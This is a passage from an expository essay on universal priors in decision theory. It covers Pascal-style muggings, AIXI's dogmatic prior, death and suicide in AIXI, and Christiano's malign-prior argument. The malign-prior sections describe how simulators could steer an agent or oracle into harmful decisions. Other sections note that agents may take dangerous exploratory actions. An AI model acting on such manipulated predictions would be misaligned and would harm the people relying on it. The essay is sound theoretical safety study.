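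Ranges of probability avoid these results but may leave Dr. Evil without an answer. Suppose destroying the Earth is worth only 50 to him. If his chance of being the duplicate is 0.2, refusing is worth 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = 20. If it is 0.8, refusing is worth −70. Elga's 1/2 gives −25, so he should surrender. But if he uses the whole range from 0.2 to 0.8, neither option is clearly better.

### Duplicates that may not exist

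Elga's story depends on a Force that never lies. Suppose instead that the Force claims to have made a billion duplicates of Dr. Evil, and he gives this claim a probability of one in a million. Without SIA, he can ignore the message. On SIA, the claim gets about a billion times more weight, because a billion times as many people would be reading the message if it were true. The odds that he is a duplicate become about 1,000 to 1, so he should surrender.

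If he finds the claim less credible, the Force only has to name a larger number of copies, which a universal prior may hardly penalise. As in the crank's theory, the number of copies plays the same role as the mugger's payoff. Bounding his utility function wouldn't protect him, because the threatened torture is never worse than −100.

### Boltzmann brains

Copies could also arise by chance. A *Boltzmann brain* is an observer that forms through a random fluctuation in matter near thermal equilibrium, perhaps with false memories of a normal life, and soon dissolves. Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, explains that if such fluctuations continue for much longer than 10^(10^66) years, these brains may vastly outnumber ordinary observers, and some would be locally identical to you. By Elga's principle, you should then be almost certain that you are one of them. Carroll argues that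 this belief undermines itself, because your evidence for the cosmological theory comes from your memories of physics. If you are a Boltzmann brain, those memories arose by chance and aren't evidence for anything. Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, agrees that such theories undermine themselves but thinks Bayes's rule is enough to reject them. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues against rejecting them on these grounds, because an observer with a universal prior would expect an ordinary future even in a universe full of Boltzmann brains. The Boltzmann brain problem isn't a Pascal's mugging either, since the supposed probability is close to 1 and there is no enormous stake. Believing you are a Boltzmann brain would also make little difference to long-term plans, because a brain about to dissolve has almost nothing to gain or lose from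 them.

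## Can a universal prior misdirect an agent whose utilities are bounded?

Bounding the utility function keeps every expected utility finite under a universal prior, so de Blanc's theorems no longer apply, and it limits what a mugger can offer. But bounding the utility function doesn't guarantee sensible choices. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies AIXI agents whose rewards always lie between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is the discounted average of its expected rewards, so it also lies between 0 and 1. The agents have finitely many actions and perceptions, which ensures that a best policy exists. Leike and Hutter vary only the universal machine, which determines how long each program is, and find machines on which AIXI behaves disastrously.

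The choice of machine matters much less for a predictor. *Realism about the external world* (2026) notes that researchers who study these priors prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine. If a 100-bit program generates the data, a predictor's total error is at most 100 × ln 2, or about 69. On another machine that needs a 200-bit interpreter to run the same program, the limit is 300 × ln 2, or about 208. The extra 139 stays fixed however long the data continue.

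A predictor sees the correct symbol whatever it guessed, while an agent sees only the results of the action it took. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy, but it may never learn what other actions would have led to.

### A machine that scrambles actions

Suppose an agent has two possible actions in each cycle, 0 and 1, and cares only about the first m cycles. Leike and Hutter start with an ordinary universal machine U and build a second machine, U′, on which every program begins with m extra bits, s. If the kth bit of s is 1, U′ swaps the agent's two actions in cycle k. Otherwise it runs the rest of the program, p, as U would:

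U′(s p, actions) = U(p, actions xor s)

With m = 2, there are four equally weighted settings of s: 00, 01, 10 and 11. If the agent chooses 1 twice, the environment receives 11, 10, 01 or 00, depending on the setting. If it chooses 0 twice, the environment receives 00, 01, 10 or 11. These are the same four inputs with the same weights, so the agent expects the same rewards either way. The same is true of every other policy, so the agent's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Leike and Hutter call this prior the *indifference prior*.

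Experience doesn't help the agent choose between actions. Even if pressing a button has produced a reward in each of the first thousand cycles, the next bit of s is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the agent has no reason to press it again.

The cancelling reply to Pascal's mugging would work on U′, because a program that starts swapping the effects of paying and refusing today needs no more bits than one that never swaps them. The mugger's threats would cancel exactly, but so would every reason to call the fire brigade when the house is on fire.

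Leike and Hutter admit that U′ is unnatural. It has no programs of m bits or fewer, so an agent that lives for a million cycles needs a machine whose shortest program is more than a million bits long. The result no longer holds if the agent's lifetime increases and the machine stays the same. If every program is longer than m bits, a predictor also has no guarantee of making fewer than m errors in m steps. The indifference prior is therefore poor evidence that acting is harder than predicting.

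### The dogmatic prior

The second construction needs no such enormous programs. Choose any computable policy π, such as always pulling the left of two levers. Let ξ be an ordinary universal prior over environments, and let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like ξ for as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, ν gives it a reward of 0, and it goes on doing so forever. Leike and Hutter call this hell. For any small number ε, they then define the *dogmatic prior*

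ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

Every computable environment still has a positive weight, so ξ′ is a universal prior too. Now take any history h in which the agent has followed π so far, and write V(h) for the value that ξ gives to continuing with π. The theorem is that

if V(h) > ε, the action that π recommends is the only optimal one under ξ′.

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it sees, so the odds between them stay at 1 to ε. Continuing with π is worth V(h) under either hypothesis. Deviating is worth nothing if ν is true and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε). This is less than ε, so the agent doesn't deviate.

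Setting ε to 1/19 makes the odds 19 to 1, a 95% probability of hell. Suppose the left lever pays a steady 0.1 and the right lever would in fact pay 0.9. The agent calculates that pulling the right lever is worth at most

0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05

The agent therefore pulls the left lever forever and misses out on 0.8 in every cycle. After a million pulls, it still gives hell a probability of 95%, because none of its actions could test that belief. The figure of 0.05 already includes the benefit of experimenting, since it assumes that the right lever leads to the best possible future if there is no hell.

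The prior can be even less dogmatic if the agent already earns a high reward. If the agent earns 0.8 and expects deviating to be worth 0.9 unless it leads to hell, a 12% chance of hell is enough to stop it, since 0.88 × 0.9 is about 0.79. These probabilities are far too large for a Pascal's mugging, and the stake can't exceed 1.

The same prior is good for forecasting what the agent will see, because ξ and ξ′ make identical predictions as long as the agent pulls the left lever. Leike and Hutter give an example in which an agent earns 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly and 0 for each mistake. A dogmatic prior can commit it to a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random. The agent can learn to predict that its next answer will earn nothing, but it gives that answer anyway because it expects something worse if it departs from the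 policy.

### How strange is a dogmatic machine?

Requiring short interpreters in both directions would limit how much bias a machine can introduce, but it might not exclude all of these machines. Running ordinary programs on the indifference prior's machine takes m extra bits, so the requirement would exclude that machine when m is large. For the dogmatic prior's machine, Leike and Hutter put the number of extra bits at −log₂ ε, rounded up, which is only 5 in the lever example. The interpreter in the other direction has to describe the policy, but "always pull left" is short.

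The requirement also depends on a choice of reference machine for measuring the interpreters. Markus Müller tried to avoid this choice by weighting machines according to how easily they simulate one another. He looked for weights that this process would leave unchanged, but none exist.

Leike and Hutter say that a dogmatic prior can trap not only AIXI but any agent that averages over environments that respond to its actions, if we can reweight those environments freely. One exception is an agent that looks further and further ahead in a class of environments where it can always recover from its mistakes. Such an agent eventually learns to act optimally. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a "Gödel prior" that prevents AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI with limits on time and program length, from acting at all.

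### What remains of AIXI's optimality?

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains the sense in which AIXI is optimal. It doesn't earn the highest reward in every environment, but no other agent has a higher expected reward when we average over all computable environments with universal weights. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used this average as a measure of intelligence. If w(μ) is the weight of environment μ and V(π, μ) is the value of policy π in it, the policy's intelligence is

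Υ(π) = the sum of w(μ) × V(π, μ) over all computable environments μ

AIXI gets the highest possible score if the test and the agent use the same machine, but it can score near 0 if they use different ones. Let a be the first action that AIXI takes, and consider an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever if the first action is a and 1 forever otherwise. The test's universal prior can give this environment a weight of 99.9%. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

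Leike and Hutter also keep the test fixed and change the agent, finding for any version of the test a dogmatic prior with which AIXI scores arbitrarily close to the minimum. And for any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a version of the test on which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. The definition of a universal prior allows these weights, though nobody would choose them on purpose.

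AIXI is also *Pareto optimal*, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This doesn't depend on the choice of machine, but Leike and Hutter prove that it is true of every policy. If a rival policy seems to beat yours, the two must choose different actions after some history. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever after your policy's action and 0 forever after the rival's. Your policy does better there, so the rival does not do at least as well in every environment.

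### Should the agent explore anyway?

Leike and Hutter trace these failures to a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts the future has to start collecting reward before it knows much about its environment, so it relies on its prior. It then avoids actions that have low expected value under the prior, which preserves the prior's bias. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp adds exploration. In every computable environment, and for any choice of universal machine, the time-averaged gap between the value of its policy and the best value still available to it shrinks to zero.

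The agent is compared only with the best result still available, so one that walks into an inescapable trap may soon be doing as well as anyone can in the trap. Leike and Hutter also warn that BayesExp has to take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. In the lever example, it would have to pull the right lever even though it assigned a 95% probability to losing all future reward.

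A decade later, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still gives the dogmatic prior as a notable reason why AIXI may never learn to act optimally. It recommends exploring by Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. About one pick in 20 would be a hypothesis with no threat of hell, so the agent would probably try the right lever soon.

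Exploring saves the agent if hell isn't real and ruins it if hell is real. The agent calculates that exploring has an expected utility of at most 0.05, against 0.1 for staying put, so it can explore only by giving up expected-utility maximisation, even though the prior caused the trouble.

### Missing probability as death

A universal prior is a semimeasure, so the probabilities of the agent's possible next perceptions may add up to less than 1. Leike and Hutter regard this mainly as a technical device. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. If no perception arrives, the agent can't act again, because a policy chooses an action only after a complete history.

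Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that maximises expected reward treats death exactly like a permanent state with a reward of 0. Nobody has to choose that value, because cycles that never happen add nothing to the total. Death is therefore the worst possible outcome if rewards run from 0 to 1, and the best if they run from −1 to 0. They also show that an agent that knows its environment will avoid an action that brings certain immediate death if rewards are non-negative and some other action has a non-zero value. If all rewards are negative, the agent will take such an action whenever one is available.

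Adding the same constant to every utility normally changes no decisions, because it raises every option's expected utility equally. Here it raises an option's value in proportion to how much of the discounted future the agent expects to live through, which can differ between options.

Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the value of death with a "perilous" environment. In each cycle, the agent chooses action 1 or action 2 and receives the same number as its reward, but action 2 has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction first. The discount in cycle t is 2^-t. Always choosing action 1 is worth

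1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1

An agent that always chooses action 2 has a chance of only 2^-t of collecting the reward in cycle t, so this policy is worth

2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3

and the agent should play safe. Now subtract 3 from each reward, so that action 1 pays −2 and action 2 pays −1. The safe policy is worth −2 × 1 = −2 and the risky one −1 × 1/3 = −1/3, so the agent should take the risk.

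The order of the policies changes as soon as we subtract more than 1/2 from the rewards, even if none of them becomes negative. If we subtract 1, for example, the safe policy is worth 0 and the risky one 1/3.

This anomaly arises because the utility function leaves out the value of death. Suppose we include death as an explicit state with a reward of 0 and subtract 3 from that reward as well. The risky policy is then worth 2/3 − 3 = −7/3, and the safe one is still better. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that the effect could be useful, because an AI with negative rewards might destroy itself once it became capable enough, before it could threaten people. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk.

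### What survival teaches

An agent can't learn from its own death, which distorts what it learns about danger. Suppose one environment has a 10% chance of death in every cycle, and a safe twin is otherwise identical. Each cycle the agent survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous environment against the safe one by 0.9, and nothing the agent can observe raises them. If the safe twin starts out a thousand times less probable, then after 100 cycles the odds have shifted by a factor of about 38,000, and the agent thinks the safe twin is about 38 times as likely as the dangerous one.

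If the dangerous environment is the real one, only about one agent in 38,000 survives that long. That agent is confident that it is safe, but it has a 10% chance of dying in the next cycle. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the danger on the path it actually follows goes to zero, and they compare this to the observation selection effects that Bostrom studies. However, the agent doesn't necessarily conclude that it is immortal. If jumping off a cliff means certain death and the agent never jumps, it learns nothing about cliffs and may still believe they are deadly.

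### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches an agent's chance of dying. A program in the prior may stop producing output while the world continues. They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance about what happens next. The agent then considers every probability distribution that divides the missing probability among the possible continuations, and values each policy by its expected utility under the distribution that is worst for that policy.

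The mathematical tool for this is the *Choquet integral*. For a utility u that is never negative, it is

∫ ν(u ≥ b) db, with b running from 0 to infinity

where ν(u ≥ b) is the probability that ν guarantees to outcomes with a utility of at least b. Suppose a prize is either 1 or 2. A hypothesis gives a probability of 1/2 to a prize of 2 and makes no prediction about the rest. A prize of at least 1 is certain, while a prize of at least 2 has a guaranteed probability of only 1/2, so the integral is 1 + 1/2 = 1.5. This is the same as assuming that the missing half goes to the smaller prize.

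In the perilous environment, the lowest possible reward is 1. If we assume that the agent gets this reward in every cycle with no prediction, the risky policy gains another 2/3 and is worth 4/3. It is now better than the safe policy, and subtracting 3 from every reward doesn't change the order. If 0 is also a possible reward, the worst continuation adds nothing, so the Choquet value equals the ordinary one. A third approach, Solomonoff's normalisation, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, which makes the risky policy worth 2.

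| How the agent treats missing probability | Safe | Risky | Safe, minus 3 | Risky, minus 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 | −2 | −1/3 |
| Ignorance, lowest reward 1 | 1 | 4/3 | −2 | −5/3 |
| Ignorance, lowest reward 0 | 1 | 2/3 | −2 | −7/3 |
| Normalised away | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 |

The worst-case rule solves the problem of shifting rewards, but it makes the agent's choice depend on which rewards it regards as possible. Adding a reward of 0 to that list makes the agent play safe, even if it has never received that reward and no hypothesis predicts it. Wyeth and Hutter say that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism, and suggest that a well-justified form of normalisation might be better. An agent can't settle the question from experience, because it never observes a cycle in which no perception arrives.

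### Convergence or computability?

Even for prediction, the choice of universal machine may matter. Defenders of Solomonoff's prior answer the objection that it depends on the machine by saying that different universal priors come to agree as data accumulate. They answer the objection that no program can compute it by saying that a program can approximate it. But the approximations may not come to agree.

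Universal priors converge because they are within constant factors of one another and therefore assign probability zero to the same events. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two probability distributions with this property almost surely merge when updated on the same evidence. But an agent can use only a computable approximation, and Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every computable probability distribution assigns probability zero to some computable sequence.

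We can construct such a sequence by starting with a 0 and then repeatedly adding whichever bit the distribution makes less likely, given the bits so far. The distribution never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2, so the whole infinite sequence has probability zero. But the sequence is computable, because a program can calculate the distribution's probabilities and pick the less likely bit each time.

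A simple example is Laplace's rule, which says that after n bits, k of them 1s, the next bit is a 1 with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). After a 0, the probability of a 1 is 1/3, so we add a 1, the less likely bit. The two bits are now equally likely, and we break the tie with a 0. The probability of a 1 is then 2/5, so we add another 1. Continuing this way gives the alternating sequence 010101…, but Laplace's rule never gives the actual next bit a probability above 1/2. A second computable prior that gives some weight to strict alternation will soon give each correct bit a probability close to 1, so the two priors' predictions never converge on this sequence.

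A good approximation to Solomonoff's prior would recognise 010101…, but it would miss some other computable pattern, and two approximations may miss different ones. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved that if one prior gives a positive probability to something that another rules out, it must also give a positive probability to the two priors moving towards maximal disagreement as they are updated on the same evidence. One could accept only approximations that miss the same patterns, but that would rule out those patterns in advance, and the universal prior was supposed to be able to learn any computable pattern.

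A defender can reply that the agent's real prior is the uncomputable one, and that the approximations are only tools for working out what it implies. But it is doubtful that a physical agent can have a prior it can't compute. Anyone who wants a usable prior therefore has to defend their choice of machine, since more data may never make up for a bad one. Convergence holds only for an ideal predictor, and the dogmatic agent would keep pulling the left lever even if it could perfectly forecast what it was about to see.

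## Could simulators inside the universal prior steer an agent?

The dogmatic prior misleads an agent only because somebody has built a universal machine that favours one policy. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that an ordinary universal prior can also misdirect people who rely on it. Some of its short programs generate universes with intelligent life, and the inhabitants may want to influence decisions in other universes, including ours. He called such a prior "malign". In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu (2020) fills in the steps of the argument and tries to quantify them.

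### From a short program to a false prediction

Suppose you use the universal prior to predict what somebody will type next. Xu lists four programs that could do this. One simulates the typist and the room, another the whole Earth, and a third the universe from its beginning. The fourth simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants are simulating ours, and outputs what the typist does in their simulation.

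The universal prior doesn't depend on running time, and bigger simulations may have shorter programs. The early universe, for example, is probably much easier to describe than a furnished room. Even the fourth program could be the shortest if the other universe has simple laws and its inhabitants make their copy of the typing easy to find.

The argument has five steps:

1. Some very short programs generate universes that are rich enough for intelligent life to evolve.
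2. Some of the inhabitants work out their own physics, notice how simple it is, and realise that what they do affects the universal prior.
3. Some of them care about what happens in other universes, and they look for agents there who use the universal prior to make important decisions.
4. They work out what data such an agent receives and reproduce it in a part of their universe that a short program would read from.
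5. They go on matching the data until the agent faces a decisive choice, and then they display whatever will make it choose as they wish.

For the fourth step, a program has to specify how to turn a universe into a string of bits. Xu's example is a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, outputs 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. We could control that output by moving iron. This would have little effect on the universal prior, because the program is complicated, but the simulators would look for the simplest such outputs they could control.

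The simulators' program contains only the laws and starting conditions of their universe, and the inhabitants choose when the predictions go wrong. The fifth step therefore needs no extra bits to specify that moment, unlike the cancelling reply to Pascal's mugging, which needed extra bits for a date.

Until then, their program predicts the agent's data as well as the true program, so updating by Bayes's rule doesn't lower its probability relative to the true one. The simulators might target the agent's decision about which computer program to write and run next. In Xu's most dramatic version, they get the agent to write a program that creates them in the agent's own universe.

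### Counting the bits

The simulators matter only if their program is short enough compared with the program for the ordinary hypothesis. The ordinary program has to describe our physical laws and starting conditions, then give an address for the data: the planet, the camera, the starting time and the way of turning the signal into bits. Physics doesn't make a camera on Earth a natural place to read from, so the address may be long.

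The simulators can choose a place with a short address. They still have to single out our data from everything they could display, but they need to consider only data that somebody uses for an important decision, and only if that person's universal machine gives the simulators' universe a high weight. Participants in the debate call this restriction the *anthropic update*. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable machine, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Concentrating on these cases would save the simulators roughly 30 to 40 bits.

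The following numbers are invented, to show how the comparison works:

| Bits needed for | Ordinary hypothesis | Simulators' hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions | 300 | 300 |
| Where and how to read the data | 200 | 60 |
| A 1 in 1,000 chance that the simulators try | 0 | 10 |
| Our data, out of 2^100 important streams | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 500 | 470 |

The simulator hypothesis is 30 bits shorter than the ordinary one, so the agent should consider it about a billion times more likely. But if the camera's address took 160 bits instead of 200, the ordinary hypothesis would be 10 bits shorter, and the simulator hypothesis would get only about a thousandth of the probability. Nobody knows the real lengths to within 40 bits, so we can't tell from this argument which of these situations we are in.

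Xu tries to estimate the simulators' side using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. The game takes about 6 bytes in a programming language that suits it. He allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an eight-by-eight square and 2 to specify which cell to read and how often. The total is 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and he suggests a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.

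The starting pattern is the weakest part of this estimate. Xu notes that ten live cells can be enough for a pattern that grows forever, but he doesn't have an example of a small pattern that leads to intelligent life. He then compares his total with the million bytes or more of information in the observations of an agent making an important decision. This comparison is misleading because the ordinary program also generates those observations, from the laws and the address, rather than storing them. Only the difference in length between the two programs counts.

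A third program might outweigh both. It would search possible worlds for data that people use in important decisions and output that data directly, without simulating any life that might have its own aims. One critic of Christiano guessed that this search would take about 30 bits to specify. He guessed 96 for the simulators: 18 for life to evolve, 18 for the output to start late enough, 40 for the simulators to guess which output they control, 15 for them to decide to imitate the data, and 5 for them to decide to deviate. Both programs would then need the same number of further bits to single out our data. On these guesses, the search program has about 10^20 times the weight of the program containing the simulators.

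Christiano replied that a conspicuous signal built by an advanced civilisation should be easier to specify than the idea of an important decision. The last two guesses together imply that only one civilisation in a million tries this, which he found surprisingly low. The critic's own range for the 40-bit item was 18 to 150 bits, so his figures do little to settle the question.

### Would they know where to write?

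The same critic doubted that the simulators could control the output at all. They can study everything in their universe except how the program reads it. For every program that outputs a 1 when a certain cell is on, an equally long one outputs a 0 when that cell is on. In his view, they would have to make burdensome changes to their world without knowing how those changes would affect the output.

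Christiano answers that a wrong guess of this kind adds one bit to the simulators' hypothesis, and the ordinary hypothesis needs the same bit to specify which way round to read the camera. The simulators can also write in many places at once. Suppose our own physics were the Game of Life. A file on a computer would be an irregular pattern of cells inside a moving hard drive, which is hard to describe. A civilisation that wanted a simple program to find its message could build something much easier to read. It would only have to do this better than someone who installed a camera without considering how easily such a program could find its output.

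Timing raises a similar problem. If a program starts reading a cell when the universe begins, it will output billions of useless bits before anyone evolves who can control the cell, and the agent's data will rule the program out. Xu replies that specifying a very late time step takes few extra bits, because some enormous numbers have short descriptions, a fact Pascal's mugger also relied on. The ordinary program needs a late start too, because its data begins only once somebody builds the camera.

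Another objection is that civilisations with different values would push the agent in different directions and cancel out, and that they might foresee this and not try. Xu answers that the simplest universe may dominate, since a universe 10 bits simpler than its rivals outweighs a thousand of them combined. Even a hundred equally simple civilisations could avoid cancelling out by each acting with a probability of 1%. Each would take a penalty of about 7 bits, which could be worth accepting for control over another universe.

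### Can a computable being target an uncomputable prior?

The blogger nostalgebraist raised doubts that are harder to answer. No program can compute the universal prior, so the simulators, who live inside a program, can affect it but can't compute it or simulate anyone who does. They must therefore be studying people who use a computable substitute. A practical substitute would favour fast programs, because its users wouldn't want to wait for a universe to evolve before getting a prediction. The simulators' program is extremely slow, so they can't affect that substitute.

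Even if the substitute did include the simulators' program, they would face a second problem. To find out what the agent will read, they would have to simulate an agent that runs a program containing them. A simulation of yourself always runs slower than you do, so by the time the simulated agent reads their message, they may be long past the point when they had to send it.

Defenders reply that the simulators don't have to run the whole calculation. An adviser can learn to sway a government without building a copy of it, and a good mathematician can often predict what other good mathematicians will conclude without simulating their brains. On this view, treating the simulators as if they knew the universal prior is a harmless simplification, like ignoring small errors in physics.

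nostalgebraist isn't convinced that the errors are harmless. The thin layer of air next to an aeroplane's wing takes up almost none of the space around it, but a model that leaves it out gets the forces on the wing badly wrong. Here the simulators approximate an agent whose own approximation includes simulators who are approximating an agent, and so on, and nobody has shown that the errors stay small all the way down. And since computable approximations may never come to agree, the problem behind *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022), the simulators also have to guess which one their target uses. One participant in the discussion agreed with most of the objection but said that it shows the scenario to be confused, not the argument to be wrong. Before asking who can manipulate an agent with an uncomputable prior, we need to say how it came to have one.

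The argument is therefore stronger as a claim about an ideal agent than as a prediction about a machine someone might build. Charlie Steiner accepts that the prior is malign but thinks it's not a big deal, and Xu concedes that the malignity may not matter in practice because the prior is so hard to compute.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, disagrees in a review of Xu's essay. She tells a story about a brilliant being whom wizards have summoned to save their world. It learns the world's physics but can't explain why it is itself rather than some other part of the world. It then works out that many simple universes contain people who would simulate a world like this one from its point of view. That would explain who it is, so it sets out to serve the simulators instead of the wizards. The being reaches this conclusion without using Solomonoff's prior. According to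 Kosoy, it needs only a preference for simple explanations, enough intelligence to reason about other universes, and hypotheses that refer directly to its own observations. She calls an agent with the last feature "cartesian", and thinks a robust defence probably has to remove that feature.

In the discussion that followed, a sceptic said he couldn't imagine becoming more than 95% confident in an argument like the summoned being's, because he would always doubt that he should be reasoning this way at all. Most people would react the same way. But an agent with a universal prior has no separate doubt about its method, so if the simulators' program is 30 bits shorter, the agent has to accept odds of a billion to one in favour of that program.

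### Predictoria and Adversaria

Cole Wyeth used to reject the malign prior argument because he thought the universal prior reflected correct reasoning. In his view, if the prior gives a high probability to being in a simulation whose owners interfere, we should take that possibility seriously too, and this doesn't mean anyone has attacked the prior. He partly changed his mind in April 2025 and explained why in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*.

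He calls the universe of the agent Predictoria and that of the simulators Adversaria. A commenter, Wei Dai, had compared them on the assumption that both have the same laws of physics, P. The length of each hypothesis is

real Predictoria: K(P) + K(its starting conditions, given P) + K(address of the planet)

simulated Predictoria: K(P) + K(Adversaria's starting conditions, given P) + K(address of the simulation)

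The second line doesn't need to describe Adversaria's technology, which develops from the starting conditions, so the two lengths could be about equal. Adversaria may even have an advantage, because it simulates only places where somebody makes decisions, and this supplies most of the information needed to pick out the right planet. Wyeth at first thought there was no such advantage, since both hypotheses have to pick out the planet. The ordinary hypothesis has to specify that information in full, because Solomonoff's prior doesn't assume that whoever is making the predictions is part of the world, and so doesn't favour a robot over the inside of a star as the source of the data. We know that anything that makes predictions about our universe is somewhere in it, so Wyeth thinks the prior is mistaken to give such a low probability to data from inside a robot, and that simulators might exploit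 this mistake.

He still has many reservations. Adversaria has to be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, because very late times may take many bits to specify. Its inhabitants must have a lot of computing power and a strong wish to influence other universes, a wish he suspects is a philosophical error. They may also have to coordinate with rival simulators whom they can't easily predict. Predictoria has to be computable, preferably simple, and able to work out what Adversaria wants.

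Running more simulations doesn't help Adversaria much. Picking out one simulation among a trillion takes about 40 bits, and the resulting penalty of 2^-40 cancels the factor of a trillion. Under the self-indication assumption, by contrast, a trillion copies would multiply the odds by a trillion.

Wyeth also expects experience to count against the Adversaria hypothesis. If the hypothesis implies an even chance of interference at each decisive moment, ten such moments without interference divide its odds by 1,024. Wei Dai answers that the simulators can stop each simulation soon after they interfere and start another from a later, untouched copy of Predictoria, so there are always many simulations that haven't yet departed from ordinary physics. Wyeth replies that moments simple enough to make good targets must eventually become rare, though he concedes that fear of Adversaria could influence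 Predictoria for many years before then.

He compares the argument to telling a dualist that it would be very surprising to be a thinking being instead of a rock, unless a thinking being had created the universe and took a personal interest in the dualist. He used to believe that Solomonoff's prior would reject this reasoning. He now thinks the prior might give it too much weight, but his best guess is still that the prior isn't malign in practice.

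### An oracle that thinks it is simulated

*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (Matolcsi, 2024) claims that the universal prior isn't essential to the argument. Matolcsi imagines that humanity has built an honest, superintelligent oracle. Hostile aliens demand territory, and people ask the oracle how likely the President is to approve of the outcome in ten years if humanity fights, and if it gives in. By any normal calculation, humans would win the war and the President would be pleased.

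The oracle reasons that simulating an oracle at such a moment takes few resources, so most oracles with its experiences are probably in simulations. The simulators' most likely motive is to influence real oracles. As far as the oracle can infer about other civilisations, the aliens' values are more common than ours, so the simulators probably favour the aliens. They will show the oracle a satisfied President if it recommends giving in and a dissatisfied one if it recommends war. The oracle therefore predicts that giving in will please the President, and humanity loses the territory as a result.

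In an infinite universe, the oracle can't just count simulations, so it needs a way to weight them. Matolcsi says that the Solomonoff prior is one way to do this, and that the original argument is otherwise the same as his. But the difference matters more than he suggests, because his oracle relies on simulators who run a great many simulations, while in Christiano's version a single simulation can be enough if it has a short address. Wyeth's point about the trillion copies therefore doesn't affect Matolcsi's oracle if it weights simulations equally.

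Matolcsi thinks the main mistake was asking for probabilities instead of expected values. Suppose there are 1,000 simulated oracles for every real one. War gains a million units of utility if the crisis is real, because whole planets are at stake, and giving in gains one unit if it's a simulation. On the probabilities alone, giving in is 99.9% likely to please the President. But the expected utilities are

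war: 1/1,001 × 1,000,000 ≈ 999

giving in: 1,000/1,001 × 1 ≈ 1

so people who care about the consequences should fight. Matolcsi applies this to himself. He thinks he is quite likely to be in a small simulation that will end when he finishes writing, but he wouldn't bet $100 on it, because the money would be useless to him if he won.

This works for somebody who cares about what happens to planets, but not for AIXI, because a reward from simulators adds as much to its total as one from anybody else. It also doesn't help a selfish person such as Dr. Evil, and Matolcsi admits he has no good advice for people who want to be selfish.

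### How much is it like a mugging?

If the simulators' program is the shortest, the agent thinks the simulators probably exist and the stakes can be small, unlike in a Pascal's mugging. Bounding the utility function is therefore no defence, as with the dogmatic prior.

If the simulators' program is 100 bits longer than the ordinary hypothesis, they have about 10^-30 of its weight, and whether they can steer an agent depends on its utility function. An agent with bounded utility can ignore them in any decision that matters much, but one that values happy lives without limit can't, because the situation meets all three conditions for a mugging. Simulators in a large universe could reward obedience by creating far more than 10^30 happy lives, and each extra bit in the description of their universe could raise that number by much more than a factor of two.

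### Could an agent refuse to respond?

A commenter on Wyeth's post suggests that the problem lies more in the agent's decision theory than in its beliefs. The simulators simulate the agent only because they expect this to influence what it does. If the agent would never do what they want, they have no reason to simulate it, and it can be more confident that it's not in a simulation.

Suppose an agent gets 1 for obeying if it is in a simulation, 1 for disobeying if it isn't, and nothing otherwise. Suppose also that simulators target agents that would obey, and that such an agent has a 90% chance of being in a simulation. Once it believes this, obeying is worth 0.9 and disobeying 0.1. But an agent with a firm policy of disobeying would never be simulated and would get 1 for certain, so an agent that chooses between whole policies can disobey. A causal decision theorist who already believes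 it is 90% likely to be in a simulation should obey, because disobeying now can't change whether it was simulated.

Another commenter replies that an agent can't decide to ignore its own beliefs. Malign hypotheses aren't marked as malign. The agent only finds that its world model predicts a terrible result for most available actions, and any decision theory needs such a model. This is right about AIXI, which can't make the weights of its hypotheses depend on its own policy. A different kind of agent might manage to ignore these predictions, but only if it could recognise which ones came from simulators and if the simulators could foresee its refusal. It would still have no protection from simulators who carry out their threats regardless.

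A system that only makes predictions cannot refuse. If the simulators' program has most of the weight, the system will give a false prediction at the decisive moment, and its users can protect themselves only by not acting on it. Xu points out that if every civilisation did this, nobody would gain by influencing the universal prior, so nobody would try. The incentive would return as soon as one civilisation started using the prior again.

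## Can a fault in the prior be told from a fault in the rule?

When an agent pays a mugger or obeys simulators, we may not be able to tell from its choices whether the fault is in its probabilities or in how it uses them. Its choices depend only on the product of probability and utility, so a probability that is a thousand times too high can have the same effect as a utility that is a thousand times too high.

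### Trading probability for utility

Choose any positive number c(s) for each state of the world s, and give a second agent these probabilities and utilities:

P′(s) = P(s) × c(s) / Z

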